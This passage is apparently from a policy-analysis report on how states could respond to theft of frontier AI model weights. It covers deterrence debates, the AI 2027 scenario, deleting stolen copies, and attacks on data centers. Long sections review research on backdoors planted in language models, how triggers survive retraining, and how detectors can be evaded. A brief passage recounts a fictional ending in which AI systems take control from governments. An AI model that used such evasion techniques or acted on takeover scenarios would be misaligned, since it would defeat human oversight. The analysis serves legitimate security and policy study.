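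Hu said he was trying to prevent a war. He thinks Washington might risk a strike if it expected China not to respond with force, so he wants to remove that expectation. This is deterrence by punishment, aimed at people who argue as Stokes does. Hu wrote as a private citizen and his threats concern military strikes, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a cyberattack on a laboratory that received stolen weights.

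### A theft and its aftermath in *AI 2027*

The most detailed story of a theft followed by retaliation is *AI 2027*, which a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

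In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and is about six months behind OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will improve its security afterwards. China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which is only a little worse than the best human hackers and triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms.

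An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic notices the transfer. The company tells the White House, and the theft is clearly a state operation. A real victim might not notice the theft or identify the thief for months.

The President authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, China's leading AI company. They do no serious immediate damage because China has already gathered 40% of its AI compute in one heavily protected zone at a nuclear power plant and disconnected the site from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, while DeepCent hurries to put Agent-2 to work on AI research.

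In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China has brought nearly all its AI compute into DeepCent's project by August, but it leaves out chips at sites without strong security because it fears further American cyberattacks. Although the American retaliation has failed, the United States regains most of its lead because DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of chips. Six months after the theft, DeepCent is two months behind.

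The White House nevertheless prepares for worse. It considers giving OpenBrain other American companies' data centers, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. It also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers as a last resort. Chinese approaches about arms control make no progress.

*AI 2027* has two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain keeps using the suspect model, which by then is Agent-4. In the ending where it does, China falls three months behind by November and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The President refuses because America has the lead that retaliation was meant to restore. Over the following months, the AI systems gradually take control from both governments.

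*AI 2027* is an illustration, so it can't count as evidence that retaliation would fail. The cyberattacks fail because *AI 2027* gives China a well-protected site before the theft. One of its authors later said they had assumed, without much confidence, that the two countries' sabotage efforts would roughly cancel out. If attackers had a larger advantage over defenders, sabotage might slow both projects considerably.

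The same author called it a toss-up whether China would steal later models too. The writers included only one theft mainly because the United States could quickly make another much harder, and because a state only two or three months behind would gain little for the effort. The author did not recall fear of further American retaliation as one of the main reasons.

### What governments have said

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly threatened sabotage in response to the theft of AI models. The American accusations over distillation don't amount to such a threat. Hu said in September that officials on both sides avoid discussing extreme confrontations in public.

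There are ordinary reasons for this silence. No government has had to respond to a confirmed theft of frontier weights, and states usually keep their plans for cyberattacks secret. A public threat would also commit a government to respond to thefts it might prefer to ignore. But a plan can't deter a thief who doesn't know about it, so a government that wants to discourage theft has to let rivals know something about its plan.

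The United States could use private talks with China to explain what would follow a theft of weights, without issuing a public ultimatum that Beijing would feel obliged to reject. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. By early September the two governments were preparing a first formal round on AI safety, with AI-enabled cyberattacks among the subjects, according to the Taiwanese outlet i-Media (2026).

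## The case against relying on sabotage

MAIM's main critics agree that a race to superintelligence could end in war or a loss of control, but they think threats of sabotage would probably fail to stop a determined rival and would make both sides more likely to attack by mistake. Most of this criticism concerns sabotage in response to a bid for dominance. Some of it is weaker when the offense is the theft of model weights, and some is stronger.

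### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he draws on work by Michael Mazarr of RAND to list seven conditions for successful deterrence. His example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the unwanted act is obvious and the threatened response includes military intervention and severe economic harm.

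Abecassis finds that MAIM falls short on most of the conditions. He does not discuss theft, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

| Condition | A rival's bid for superintelligence | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| A state cannot commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line | Not met, because progress is gradual | Met, because copying the weights is the act |
| Others can monitor the red line | Not met | Doubtful, because the victim may not notice the copying |
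| Others can communicate the red line clearly | Not met | Met |
| The threatening state is able to act | Doubtful, because sabotage probably only causes delay | Doubtful for disabling the copy, likely for harming something else |
| The threatening state is willing to act | Doubtful, above all for open attacks | Uncertain |
| The threatened harm outweighs the gain | Doubtful, because the prize is so large | Possible, because the prize is usually smaller |
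| The other state responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain | Probably met |

According to Abecassis, the main problem is the lack of a usable red line. Hendrycks has proposed an intelligence recursion as the line, but Abecassis thinks this leaves almost no margin for error. A state could move very quickly from an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software, to something like a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

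An earlier line would be hard to define. Training a model to program better usually makes it better at AI research too, even if the developer did not intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they keep improving models after the main training run. A foreign government would have to judge these capabilities from outside. A rival could also advance in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack.

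Abecassis argues that hoping to secure inspections through threats of sabotage is circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to attack at a particular point. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also note that American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. The example shows that a state can deter attacks without saying how much harm it will tolerate. But progress inside a foreign laboratory is open to interpretation, unlike a national blackout.

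The sixth condition matters more if sabotage can only delay a project. Abecassis thinks it probably can do no more than that, and Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI program. A state that expects superintelligence to bring dominance or permanent security is unlikely to abandon its project to avoid a few months' delay. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten more than its AI project. That would be deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis warns tends to be less stable than deterrence by denial. He is less sure about the last condition. Leaders often avoid large risks even when the expected gain is high, but fear of a rival's superintelligence might make them reckless.

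A threat to respond to theft has one clear advantage over MAIM, which is that everyone can understand a rule against copying another country's model weights. But a precise rule also lets a rival see what it can do without provoking a response. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes this general point about red lines in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A rival that wanted American technology could steal training methods, recruit engineers or distill the model through its public service instead of copying the weights.

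### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is a clear red line, and the victim can see it coming and tell who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back, and the counterattack would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons are hard to lose control of, and both sides understand the whole situation.

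Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks four of these features: a clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding. They are unsure about the other three, because a state might lose its ability to respond, its sabotage might fail, and it might lose control of its own AI. They add that a rival could deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, for example, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

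Mazarr's objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is more basic. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which held because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides stand ready to strike first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the game theory of the AGI race, gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I the initial cost of the attack. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

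(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If a first strike carries an initial loss of 1 and failure adds damage of 100, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed is worthwhile when the prize is worth more than about 12. If the chance of success falls to 10%, the prize must be worth more than 910. Submarines and mobile launchers make nuclear war less likely because they keep a first strike's chance of success low. A state with such weapons can also wait, since it will still be able to retaliate later.

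The paper argues that a state in second place in the AGI race is under pressure to act early. If the leader succeeds, it dominates everyone else, and if it loses control of its AI, the second-place state suffers too. Retaliation would not help in either case.

This argument assumes that AGI would bring complete domination. The political scientist James Fearon disputes that in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a nuclear power could protect its arsenal with decoys, random movements and systems kept off any network, and that an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a state that loses the race can still deter an invasion and has much less reason to sabotage the leader. His argument also weakens MAIM, which assumes that falling behind threatens a state's survival.

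Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, in which the United States did not wait for an attack. MAIM is also a policy of preemption, they argue, so it doesn't require a force that can survive an attack and strike back. Sabotage can also deter even if it can't be traced. The defender of MAIM who answered Wildeford and Delaney made the related point that when a state sabotages its rival's AI project, the rival can still sabotage that state's project.

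These are good answers on retaliation and attribution, but they make it more important to see how far a rival has progressed. A state that preempts must judge how close its rival is to a dangerous system, while a state that retaliates already knows something has been done to it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this judgment is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. The comparison with Iran is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

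### Why a threatened state might carry on

Writing for RAND in March 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it. This objection is weaker if the attack would also destroy other things the state values, because halting would spare them.

Suppose a project is worth 10 points to a state if it succeeds and nothing if the state halts it. Even with an 80% chance of losing the project to sabotage, the state can expect 2 points from continuing, so it does better to continue despite a very credible threat. If the attack would also destroy chips worth 3 points that the state could have used for ordinary AI services, the expected loss of 2.4 points exceeds the expected gain of 2, and halting becomes the better choice. RAND's objection is therefore strongest against sabotage that spoils a training run but leaves the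 hardware intact. Attacking the hardware would deter more but would be harder to keep secret.

Mazarr recalls several other objections from the same critique. Neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might block the attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Since nobody would know when the critical moment had come, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid attention. Rehman and his coauthors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

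Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state in such a standoff would want AI that strongly favored its own side and policed its rivals. If this made the systems more inclined to seek power, people would be more likely to lose control of them. Both writers accept that the risk of escalation also rises in an unrestricted race, so their criticism does not show that a world without threats of sabotage would be safer.

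RAND's objection is much weaker against a threat to punish theft. A state that decides not to steal a model keeps its own AI program and gives up only a shortcut, which may be much less than it would lose in an attack. However, the threat has to deter the thief before the theft. Afterwards, the victim could demand that the thief delete the weights, but it would have no good way to check that every backup was gone, and the thief would have little reason to comply if it expected punishment anyway.

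### Retaliation and attribution after a theft

A government that wants to punish a theft cannot use Hendrycks and Khoja's best defense of MAIM, because punishment is retaliation and requires knowing who committed the theft.

Mueller notes that retaliatory threats do little to deter a state that expects to hide its role. He is writing about attacks, but the point applies at least as well to espionage, where secrecy is normal. A company may also discover a theft before its government does. *AI Security Priorities* points out that private companies hold the most important AI assets and that deterrence policy has to cover how they work with the government. If a company kept quiet about a theft for three months, perhaps to protect its share price, any response would be delayed by three months.

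The victim might try to describe its attack as preemption, arguing that the thief was about to do something dangerous with the copy. But this would still require a form of attribution, because the victim would need to know who was using the copy and where.

Even a victim that identified the thief might struggle to find a suitable punishment. Mueller doubts that damaging a rival's AI sector in return for an attack on one's own would be enough, because a state that is losing the race might trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". An even exchange of attacks on data centers would favor a leader with more chips, but if each side wrecked the other's whole AI program, the leader would lose more. A threat to destroy the thief's AI program may therefore not deter a thief that can do the same in return, and a threat of anything worse would be harder to believe.

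How much these objections matter in practice depends on what China wants. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might let the United States reach AGI first and concentrate on using the technology. Sabotage would then make little sense for them, but espionage would be a priority. In that case, MAIM is meant to deal with an attack China doesn't intend to make, and it offers no response to Chinese theft.

### Restraint and resilience

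Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, which rests on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant scientific idea needs testing, and factories take time to build new products. If he is right, there will be no single moment when a rival can seize control of the world, and so no obvious moment to attack. He concedes that a single decisive threshold would change this. An intelligence recursion is such a threshold, so he and Hendrycks disagree mainly about how likely it is.

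Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and prepare all of society for attacks and accidents. That preparation is the center of the plan and includes better cybersecurity, protection for power grids and other infrastructure, disaster recovery, and dispersed and hardened AI facilities. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, advises against that kind of hardening.

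Mazarr does not discuss theft, but his plan suggests how a victim would initially respond. The victim would find out which model the thief had taken, use its own copy to see what the thief could now do, and warn the companies most at risk. It might also impose sanctions or expel diplomats. It would not attack the thief's data centers to slow the thief's work, because that would break the promise of restraint. But Mazarr wants to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate against an AI-enabled attack, so the thief would still have to fear a response if it used the model to cause serious harm.

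The immediate problem with relying on sabotage is that the thief keeps the model and may suffer little for taking it. Over the longer run, the victim pays for years of preparation, some of which may never prove useful. Dispersing AI facilities makes them harder to sabotage, but it also gives spies more sites to break into if each one holds the weights.

A promise of restraint is also hard to verify. *Demonstrating Restraint* draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a deterrent threat works only if the other side believes it will be safe if it cooperates. The paper considers a speculative remedy in which a country's AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure would automatically degrade on credible evidence that the country had broken its word. The United States could get around this by training new AI without the mechanism. The paper suggests that discovering such an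 AI could itself trigger the penalty, but it may be no easier to detect than a secret AI project is now.

### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War, when nuclear powers became safer by building forces that could ride out a surprise attack. The paper calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race develops and to leave the government with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

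A victim following this strategy would treat theft as one of several ways an adversary could obtain advanced AI. It would study the stolen model's possible military uses and adjust its defenses, much as it would if the adversary had trained the model itself. It would have no pressing need to destroy the copy, strike before the model became useful, or identify the thief within days. This is an inference about how the strategy would apply to theft, based on the fact that the strategy does not depend on staying ahead.

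Mueller warns in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a state bears most of the cost of defenses whether or not an attack comes. An AI industry also has many weak points, including chip factories, power lines and researchers, and an attacker can choose one that nobody has protected. Private companies may resist spending on backups and security that slow their work. But most of these measures threaten nobody, so they shouldn't alarm a rival the way preparations for sabotage would.

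A July 2026 paper for RAND suggests that, in plausible intermediate scenarios, a country that loses the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if it is modestly more resilient to the disruption AI causes. A victim of theft that believed this would have less reason to treat losing a lead of several months as an emergency. But resilience would not punish the thief, so the victim's government might also need sanctions to discourage a second theft.

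### Earlier red lines

Abecassis would keep the threat of force but use it much earlier. He suggests red lines at producing advanced chips or concentrating compute in data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily than progress toward a recursion. These limits would prevent states from developing superintelligence, whereas MAIM would let them approach it and threaten them when they were close. He acknowledges that his proposal would delay some of the benefits of AI.

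*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on AI training, to be enforced by a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a project that continued.

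Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's results in five years with about 1/243 of the computation. Without limits on research, the coalition would have to keep lowering its thresholds until ordinary computers became a concern.

The proposal does not say how a victim should respond to theft. Under its rules, theft would not trigger an attack, and the coalition would act only if the thief gathered unmonitored chips or began a prohibited training run. The day after a theft, the victim would therefore ask inspectors to look for unusual activity at the thief's data centers. It would not need to prove who stole the weights, because the limits apply to everyone. Neither MAIM nor a threat of retaliation can avoid this attribution problem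 when the offense is theft.

The limits are much less useful against a model that is already dangerous. Scher and colleagues designed them mainly to control training, and say governments would need more invasive controls on use if someone had already trained an AI capable of catastrophic harm. A thief might be able to run a stolen copy for a small group of hackers on the 16 chips the agreement leaves unmonitored.

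The victim would also have to accept the limits itself. If the victim were the United States, it would have to give up its lead in AI to prevent China from using a stolen model to catch up or move ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, along with losses to industry and the risk that inspections would leak sensitive information, and they say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A theft could make the agreement harder to negotiate, because the victim would have to let in inspectors from the country that had just stolen its model.

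## Whether a stolen copy can be disabled

To take a stolen model away from the thief, the victim has to destroy every copy. One surviving file works as well as the original, and the thief can duplicate it again within hours. Because deletion is so hard, researchers have also looked for ways to modify a model before any theft so that a stolen copy would be useless.

### Why deletion is hard

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief can lock one drive in a safe and send another to an embassy, and no hacker can reach either while it is unplugged. Every data center that runs the model also holds copies. Training the model further produces a new file that the victim might not recognize.

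Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any given copy, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all n copies is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five copies and 12% for twenty. To have a 90% chance of destroying all twenty, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance of destroying each one.

The attempts would not be fully independent. A victim that controls a whole network might delete everything on it at once, so twenty copies there could be little harder to destroy than one. But the drive in the safe makes the victim's task much harder. If the victim has a 99% chance of destroying each of nineteen online copies and a 5% chance of destroying the offline one, its chance of destroying them all is about 4%. Its success depends more on the best-hidden copy than on the number of copies, and it can't tell whether it has missed one.

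Deletion becomes hopeless if the thief publishes the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues call dangerous models released this way "irreversibly proliferated". A state has little reason to give away a model it worked to steal, but it might threaten to publish it if the victim started deleting copies.

### Governments that wiped stolen data

Governments have deleted stolen data from criminals' servers. In 2022, hackers stole customer records from Medibank, an Australian health insurer. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence agency, traced 502 gigabytes of the records to ZServers, a Russian hosting company that promised criminal customers it would ignore takedown requests. A model with half a trillion weights would take up about the same space.

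The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) cut ZServers off from its own servers, according to ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement*. Abigail Bradshaw, the agency's head, said it had deleted about 250 terabytes of stolen data from hosts like ZServers in a year. Dutch police also seized 127 of the company's machines in Amsterdam. In the ASD's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–25*, the defense minister says the hacking operation made it possible to sanction the company in February 2025.

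The operation disrupted a criminal business and helped expose the people behind it, but it couldn't make the Medibank records private again. The hackers had already published 9.7 million of them on the dark web, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber sanction imposed on Russian cybercriminal for 2022 Medibank Private compromise* (2024). Stolen copies can also spread quickly. After hackers posted 1.4 terabytes of files stolen from the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, people in several foreign jurisdictions downloaded them, The Weekend Australian's *defence loses top secrets in hack* reported.

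Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, says in its 2025–26 annual report that it disabled a ransomware group's infrastructure and deleted "a large amount of stolen data" that was for sale. This could have prevented some sales, but a group with a backup could offer the data again.

A state that steals model weights would be a much harder target than any of these criminals. Criminals have to keep stolen data within reach of buyers and often rent their servers, some in countries where the police will help the victim. An intelligence service has no customers and can keep its copies in its own buildings. In Sian Powell's *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks*, Bradshaw calls the operation against the ZServers network one of her agency's longest and most complex. The operation became public more than two years after the Medibank theft, and after that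 long a stolen model would probably be out of date.

### Hidden flaws in the weights

A developer could prepare for theft by training a backdoor into its model, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. It performs as well as before on ordinary questions, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect a backdoor.

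A stolen copy with a backdoor might give bad answers or stop working when its input contained a trigger, such as a secret phrase. But the developer can't type that phrase into a model on an isolated military network. It could choose a trigger that the thief's staff are likely to use anyway, such as a military topic, but the developer's own customers might use it too. Khilar cites a theoretical result that a backdoor does more harm to ordinary performance if its trigger resembles common inputs.

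The thief will probably train the copy further, if only to remove its safeguards, and backdoors often survive this. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes backdoors that remained highly active after the model was trained on other data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which backdoors survived even adversarial training, where developers provoke bad behavior and train the model to stop it. The training may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better. The same paper also cites evidence that aggressive enough retraining can weaken some backdoors.

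Specialized methods are better at removing backdoors. One method disturbs a model's internal calculations during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved backdoor removal even when the researchers didn't know the trigger. A thief therefore has a reasonable chance of removing a backdoor if it expects one, but may leave it in place otherwise.

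### Whether a thief could find the flaw

A careful thief would inspect the model before relying on it. The best scanner Khilar describes found 36 of 41 backdoors without a false alarm. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has the model produce text, which may repeat some of the examples that taught it the backdoor. Its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, and it works mainly on backdoors with fixed triggers.

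*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the same sampling idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A developer's backdoor would be harder to find if its trigger were a topic and a tone rather than a phrase.

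Khilar's method searches the weights for the trigger without running the model. It looks for words to which the model has become unusually sensitive compared with clean versions of the same model. In the main test, on models with a few hundred million weights, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar trained models to evade the method, it no longer found the trigger, and the backdoors still worked every time. A thief that had stolen only the finished weights would also have no clean version to compare them with.

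Backdoors may also be harder to detect in larger models, which would help the developer. Khilar reviews methods that use a model's weights to judge whether it has a backdoor, without identifying the trigger. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, one method's score fell from 1 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

However, the thief may not need to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple monitors that read a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, they detected almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to take effect, and the thief could halt the copy at that point. Permanently disabling a backdoor can be harder than detecting it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers found features inside models with 1 and 8 billion weights that identified triggers almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's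 response to them. Suppressing certain other features did stop that response.

In theory, whoever trains a model has a great advantage over anyone who inspects it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a trainer can add a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use, while the model looks just like an honestly trained one. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger result for a large class of networks: even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a backdoored network from an honest one. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, but this falls short of letting the owner disable a chatbot on command.

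*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging for the thief. Developers usually install a backdoor by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with the desired behavior. Kaneko shows that if a model can learn to recognize the trigger from such examples, a defender (here, the thief) with the weights and equally many examples can learn to recognize it too. This is compatible with the result of Bogdanov and colleagues, who allow the trainer to construct the weights in other ways.

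But a thief that stole only the weights has none of those examples. It might have to wait until the victim used the backdoor, perhaps many times, before it could apply Kaneko's result. The victim's best hope would be to use the backdoor successfully once, by surprise, when a failure would hurt the thief most. After that, the thief would know what to look for, or would go back to using its own models.

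### What a backdoor would cost its owner

The developer's own users would depend on the same flawed weights unless the developer kept a separate clean version, which the thief might steal instead. A criminal who discovered the trigger could use it against those users. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a safer design in which the trigger must carry a valid digital signature, so that someone who has seen old triggers can't make a new one. Users would still have to trust whoever held the signing key.

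Many customers would not accept a model with a backdoor, even one meant only to disable stolen copies. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and argued in court that the company's control over its models would let it insert a backdoor or "kill switch", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's two designations without deciding whether the concern was justified. The Pentagon could make this argument without pointing to an actual backdoor. A developer that had built one would find the accusation much harder to answer, especially if it came from a foreign government deciding whether to run its hospitals on the model.

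A developer could limit the damage from an accidental failure by putting backdoors only in unreleased models, which have no outside customers and may be the most valuable to steal. Only its own researchers would then be exposed. This seems the most defensible use of backdoors, but the developer would have to remove the backdoor before releasing the model, and a thief could wait and steal the version without it.

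### Announcing a flaw, truthfully or not

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that their weights contain backdoors, whether or not they do. Even a false announcement might make a thief spend months inspecting the copy or avoid using it for important work. Such an announcement would cost the developer almost nothing to prepare.

How well a bluff works depends on how much the thief can learn by scanning the model. Suppose the thief thinks there is a 50% chance that the model contains a backdoor, as the developer announced. If a scanner that detects 36 of 41 backdoors and never raises a false alarm finds nothing, that chance falls to about 11%. An agency might accept that risk for translating documents but not for writing software for its missile forces. If the thief believed that the developer had designed the backdoor to escape the scanner nine times out of ten,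 a clean result would lower the chance only to 47%.

If a developer announced that its model contained a backdoor, a spy inside the company might find out whether this was true by asking the right engineer. Customers would also hear the announcement, and they would be less able than an intelligence service to check it. The developer would lose just as much of their trust even if it had made the backdoor up. For a company that sells its model to banks and governments, that loss probably outweighs the benefit of giving a thief some extra doubt, since the thief ought to suspect a backdoor anyway.

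### Weights tied to approved hardware

A developer could also try to ensure that a stolen copy never runs on the thief's chips. In a 2024 playbook, RAND recommended keeping weights encrypted and decrypting them only inside a protected part of a chip, after checking that the chip and its software are genuine. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) identifies Nvidia's H100 as the first GPU with the necessary features. A thief who takes the encrypted file without the key cannot run the model or train it further.

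This protection ends if the thief obtains the decrypted weights, for instance through a flaw in the chip or an insider with the key, because those weights would run anywhere. Customers who use the model over the internet would barely notice the protection, so it would damage trust much less than a backdoor would. The developer, however, has to use approved chips and give its engineers less freedom to work with the weights.

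Some researchers build a lock into the model itself. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes an image classifier trained to work only when each input carries a signal from approved hardware. On a task with ten categories, where guessing would score 10%, it was right 94.13% of the time with the signal and 6.02% without it. In *AuthNet*, Cai (2024) locked image models with a secret key. Legitimate users lost an average of 1.18% in accuracy, while everyone else got only 22.03% of answers right. Cai reports that the lock withstood changes to the model and attacks designed to defeat it. But these tests were on image classifiers, so they provide little evidence of whether a lock on a stolen language model would survive retraining by a government with thousands of chips.

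The company Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights permanently into a chip, which can run only that model. It generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of an ordinary AI chip. Someone who hacked a data center that used these chips would find no ordinary weight file to copy. But the developer needs such a file to have the chips made, so a thief could try to steal it from the developer instead. The developer would also need new chips to change the weights, which is a serious drawback when models become outdated within months.

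Encryption, the most practical of these measures, works by preventing the theft of usable weights. None of the measures lets the victim reliably disable an ordinary copy once the thief has it.

### The chips that run the copy

If the victim can't delete or spoil the copy, it can still try to deprive the thief of compute. Hendrycks and colleagues note that governments can control chips more directly than algorithms or data because chips are physical objects. They propose chips that check their location and need regular permission to keep working, so that smuggled ones would shut down. They don't expect this to be perfect, and it wouldn't affect chips that the thief's own industry made without these controls. The victim would have to disable those chips by other means, such as an attack on the data center.

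Disabling some of a thief's chips helps the victim much more than deleting some of its copies of the model. A thief with one copy left out of twenty can do everything it could do before, but losing half its chips means it can run the model only about half as much. Even a temporary shutdown helps the victim, because the stolen model becomes more outdated in the meantime. A small site that serves a single intelligence agency could still escape sabotage if the victim never found it.

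## Whether a rival's data centers and training runs can be disrupted

A thief can hide stolen weights much more easily than the chips needed to train a new model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems that contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI data centers will inevitably remain vulnerable. They write that no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground takes three to five times as long and would raise the cost of a leading project to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, they argue, insiders or hackers could quietly degrade a training run. These claims are mostly plausible for a single site, but a national AI project can use many sites and continue after losing some.

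### How to estimate the delay

An attack on a project's compute delays the project by roughly the share of compute lost multiplied by the time it stays lost. For example, a project that loses 60% of its compute for six months does about 2.4 months' worth of its usual work in that time, so it ends up about 3.6 months behind.

This assumes that progress is proportional to compute. The delay would be shorter if the researchers could spend the six months on work that needs few chips, such as preparing data or fixing software. It would be longer if the next training run needed more chips than the project had left, because the run could not start.

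The government might also take chips from other users. If the project had half the country's AI chips and lost 60% of them in the attack, the country would still have 70% of its original total. The government could then bring the project back to full strength by taking 60% of the chips that ordinary companies use. The project would lose little more than the time needed to move its work, and most of the harm would fall on those companies and their customers.

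A delay of 3.6 months would restore about half of a seven-month lead that theft had erased. The same delay could matter much more during an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that pace, 3.6 months of lost work would equal three years of research at the old speed. An attacker therefore has a reason to wait until the recursion begins, though it might then notice the recursion too late to act.

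### Where the compute is

Anyone with satellite images can find the largest sites. The research group Epoch AI used such images, company disclosures and other data to study one of China's largest data centers, a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The images show where builders demolished villages to make room for it (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

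Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's cost at $6.4 billion and its compute at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the compute at the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

An attacker would therefore have to destroy about 14 sites like Horinger to remove as much compute as Colossus 2 contains. An exchange of attacks would favor the United States if each side destroyed the same amount of compute, because China has less. But if the United States destroyed Horinger and China destroyed Colossus 2, the United States would lose nearly three times as large a share of its high-end compute as China would, even though it has about five times as much. American companies are also still concentrating their compute. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest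 AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

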